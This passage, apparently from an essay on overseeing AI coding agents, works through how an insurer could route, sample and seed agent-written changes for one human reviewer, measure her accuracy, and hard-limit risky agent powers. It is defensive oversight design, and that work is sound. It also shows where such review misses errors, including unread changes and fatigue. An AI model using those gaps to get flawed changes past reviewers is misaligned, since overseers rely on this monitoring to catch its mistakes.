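Suppose coding agents write 200 changes a day to an insurance company's claims software, and one reviewer has six hours to check them. Four of the changes contain a serious error that passes the automated tests. If she reads everything, she has 1.8 minutes for each change. Programmers in *Looks Fine to Me* took about 11 minutes when they fixed a silent defect, although that included producing and repairing the code.

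**What to send.** The company could send her the 40 changes that affect payments, customer data, access rights or deletion, plus a random 20 of the other 160. If three of the four errors are in the first group, she will see an average of 3.125 errors a day, because she reads an eighth of the remaining changes. She then has six minutes for each. Reading less is worthwhile only if it makes her sufficiently better:

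3.125 × hit rate when reading 60 > 4 × hit rate when reading 200

If the reviewer would catch 40% of errors by reading every change quickly, she must catch more than 51% of the errors in the changes she reads slowly to catch more overall. The company can test this by trying both arrangements for a few weeks each. It would also have to accept that 140 changes go out unread, with nearly one serious error a day among them. It should release those changes gradually and be able to undo them, and the reviewer should read any change it can't undo.

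The 20 randomly chosen changes show whether the sorting works. If she finds as many errors per change in that sample as among the 40 the company judged risky, the company is wrong about which changes are risky.

Three seeded errors a day would add nearly one for every real error the reviewer sees. If her d′ is 2.5 and she treats misses and false alarms as equally bad, the best criterion would have her catch 54% of errors without seeds and 64% with them. She would catch about 2.0 real errors a day instead of 1.7, but raise 0.9 false alarms instead of 0.5. Checking the seeds would take about 17 minutes a day.

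The planted errors should come from real mistakes that the agents have made, especially ones that the automated tests missed. If the tests catch a planted error first, the reviewer never sees it, and if she sees only errors that the tests have already flagged, she learns to rely on the tests. Whatever she decides, the review software must then remove every planted error so that none reaches customers. She should know that the company plants errors, but not where, and should learn the result as soon as she has decided. If an automated reviewer also comments on the changes, its comments should stay hidden until she has decided.

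**What to measure.** Her hit rate on seeds is H. A second person can check the changes she sends back to find F, the share of all correct changes that she wrongly returned. From H and F, the company can calculate d′ and c and see whether a fall in hits comes with a stricter criterion. After a week she will have seen only 15 seeds, and if she caught 70% of them, the 95% margin of error would be about 23 percentage points either way. After 100 seeds, which would take nearly seven weeks, it would be about nine points. The airport figures suggest that the company would need about 14 weeks of seeds before it could fairly use her score to make decisions about her.

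Seeds cannot show how many errors of unexpected kinds she misses. For that, a second reviewer could reread 30 of her 300 changes each week without seeing her decisions. Suppose that after three months she has found 12 real errors in those changes and the second reviewer has found 10, six of which are the same. She found six of the second reviewer's ten, so her hit rate on real errors is about 60%, and the total number of errors is about

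12 × 10 ÷ 6 = 20

Together they found 16 errors, so both missed about four others. The true number is higher if they tend to miss the same errors, and the estimate is rough with so few errors. Comparing her scores on seeds and real errors is still useful. If she finds 85% of the seeds but only 60% of the real errors, the seeds are too easy.

She should also be able to choose her own breaks. When more than 60 changes need review, the extra ones should go to someone else or wait until the next day, because a longer queue would bring back the pressure to hurry. The company should describe the changes as hers to approve and the agents as tools, since some managers in the experiment by Wiles and colleagues reviewed less well when the work came from an "AI employee". This wording costs nothing, though the evidence for it is weak.

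Even in this arrangement, she would miss more than a third of the errors in the changes she reads. A second reader for the 40 risky changes might catch many of those errors, but would add several hours of work a day.

### Work that should not depend on vigilance

For some tasks, no design will make human attention good enough. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, argue that a person whose job is to approve decisions a computer has already made can provide only a "veneer of human oversight". They point out that a fuel injector works too fast for a person to follow, so engineers define its limits in advance and build them into the system.

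The insurance company's software could likewise refuse any automatic payment above $5,000, or to a bank account that the customer has not registered. These rules work as well at the end of the day as at the beginning because they don't depend on anyone staying alert. Software could also block a coding agent from accessing customer records, or save a copy of every file the agent deletes.

This approach works only if someone knows the limits in advance. Manheim and Homewood accept that it fails when the context changes or when nobody has restricted what the system can do. No simple rule can decide whether a summary describes a customer's claim fairly. Mitchell and colleagues go further, arguing that nobody can list all the ways a flexible agent might fail, so people have to supervise it while it works.

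That conclusion follows only if people would notice failures that nobody listed. Anthropic's testers refused fewer than one in seven plainly dangerous commands, and unexpected failures are likely to be harder to spot. When an error would be fast, rare and irreversible, it seems safer to deny the AI the power to make it than to ask someone to watch for it. For example, an agent that cannot send money does not need a reviewer to catch bad payments. Human review is better suited to work like the claim summaries, where the reviewer has the evidence in front of her, enough time to read it, and a chance to correct mistakes before they cause harm.
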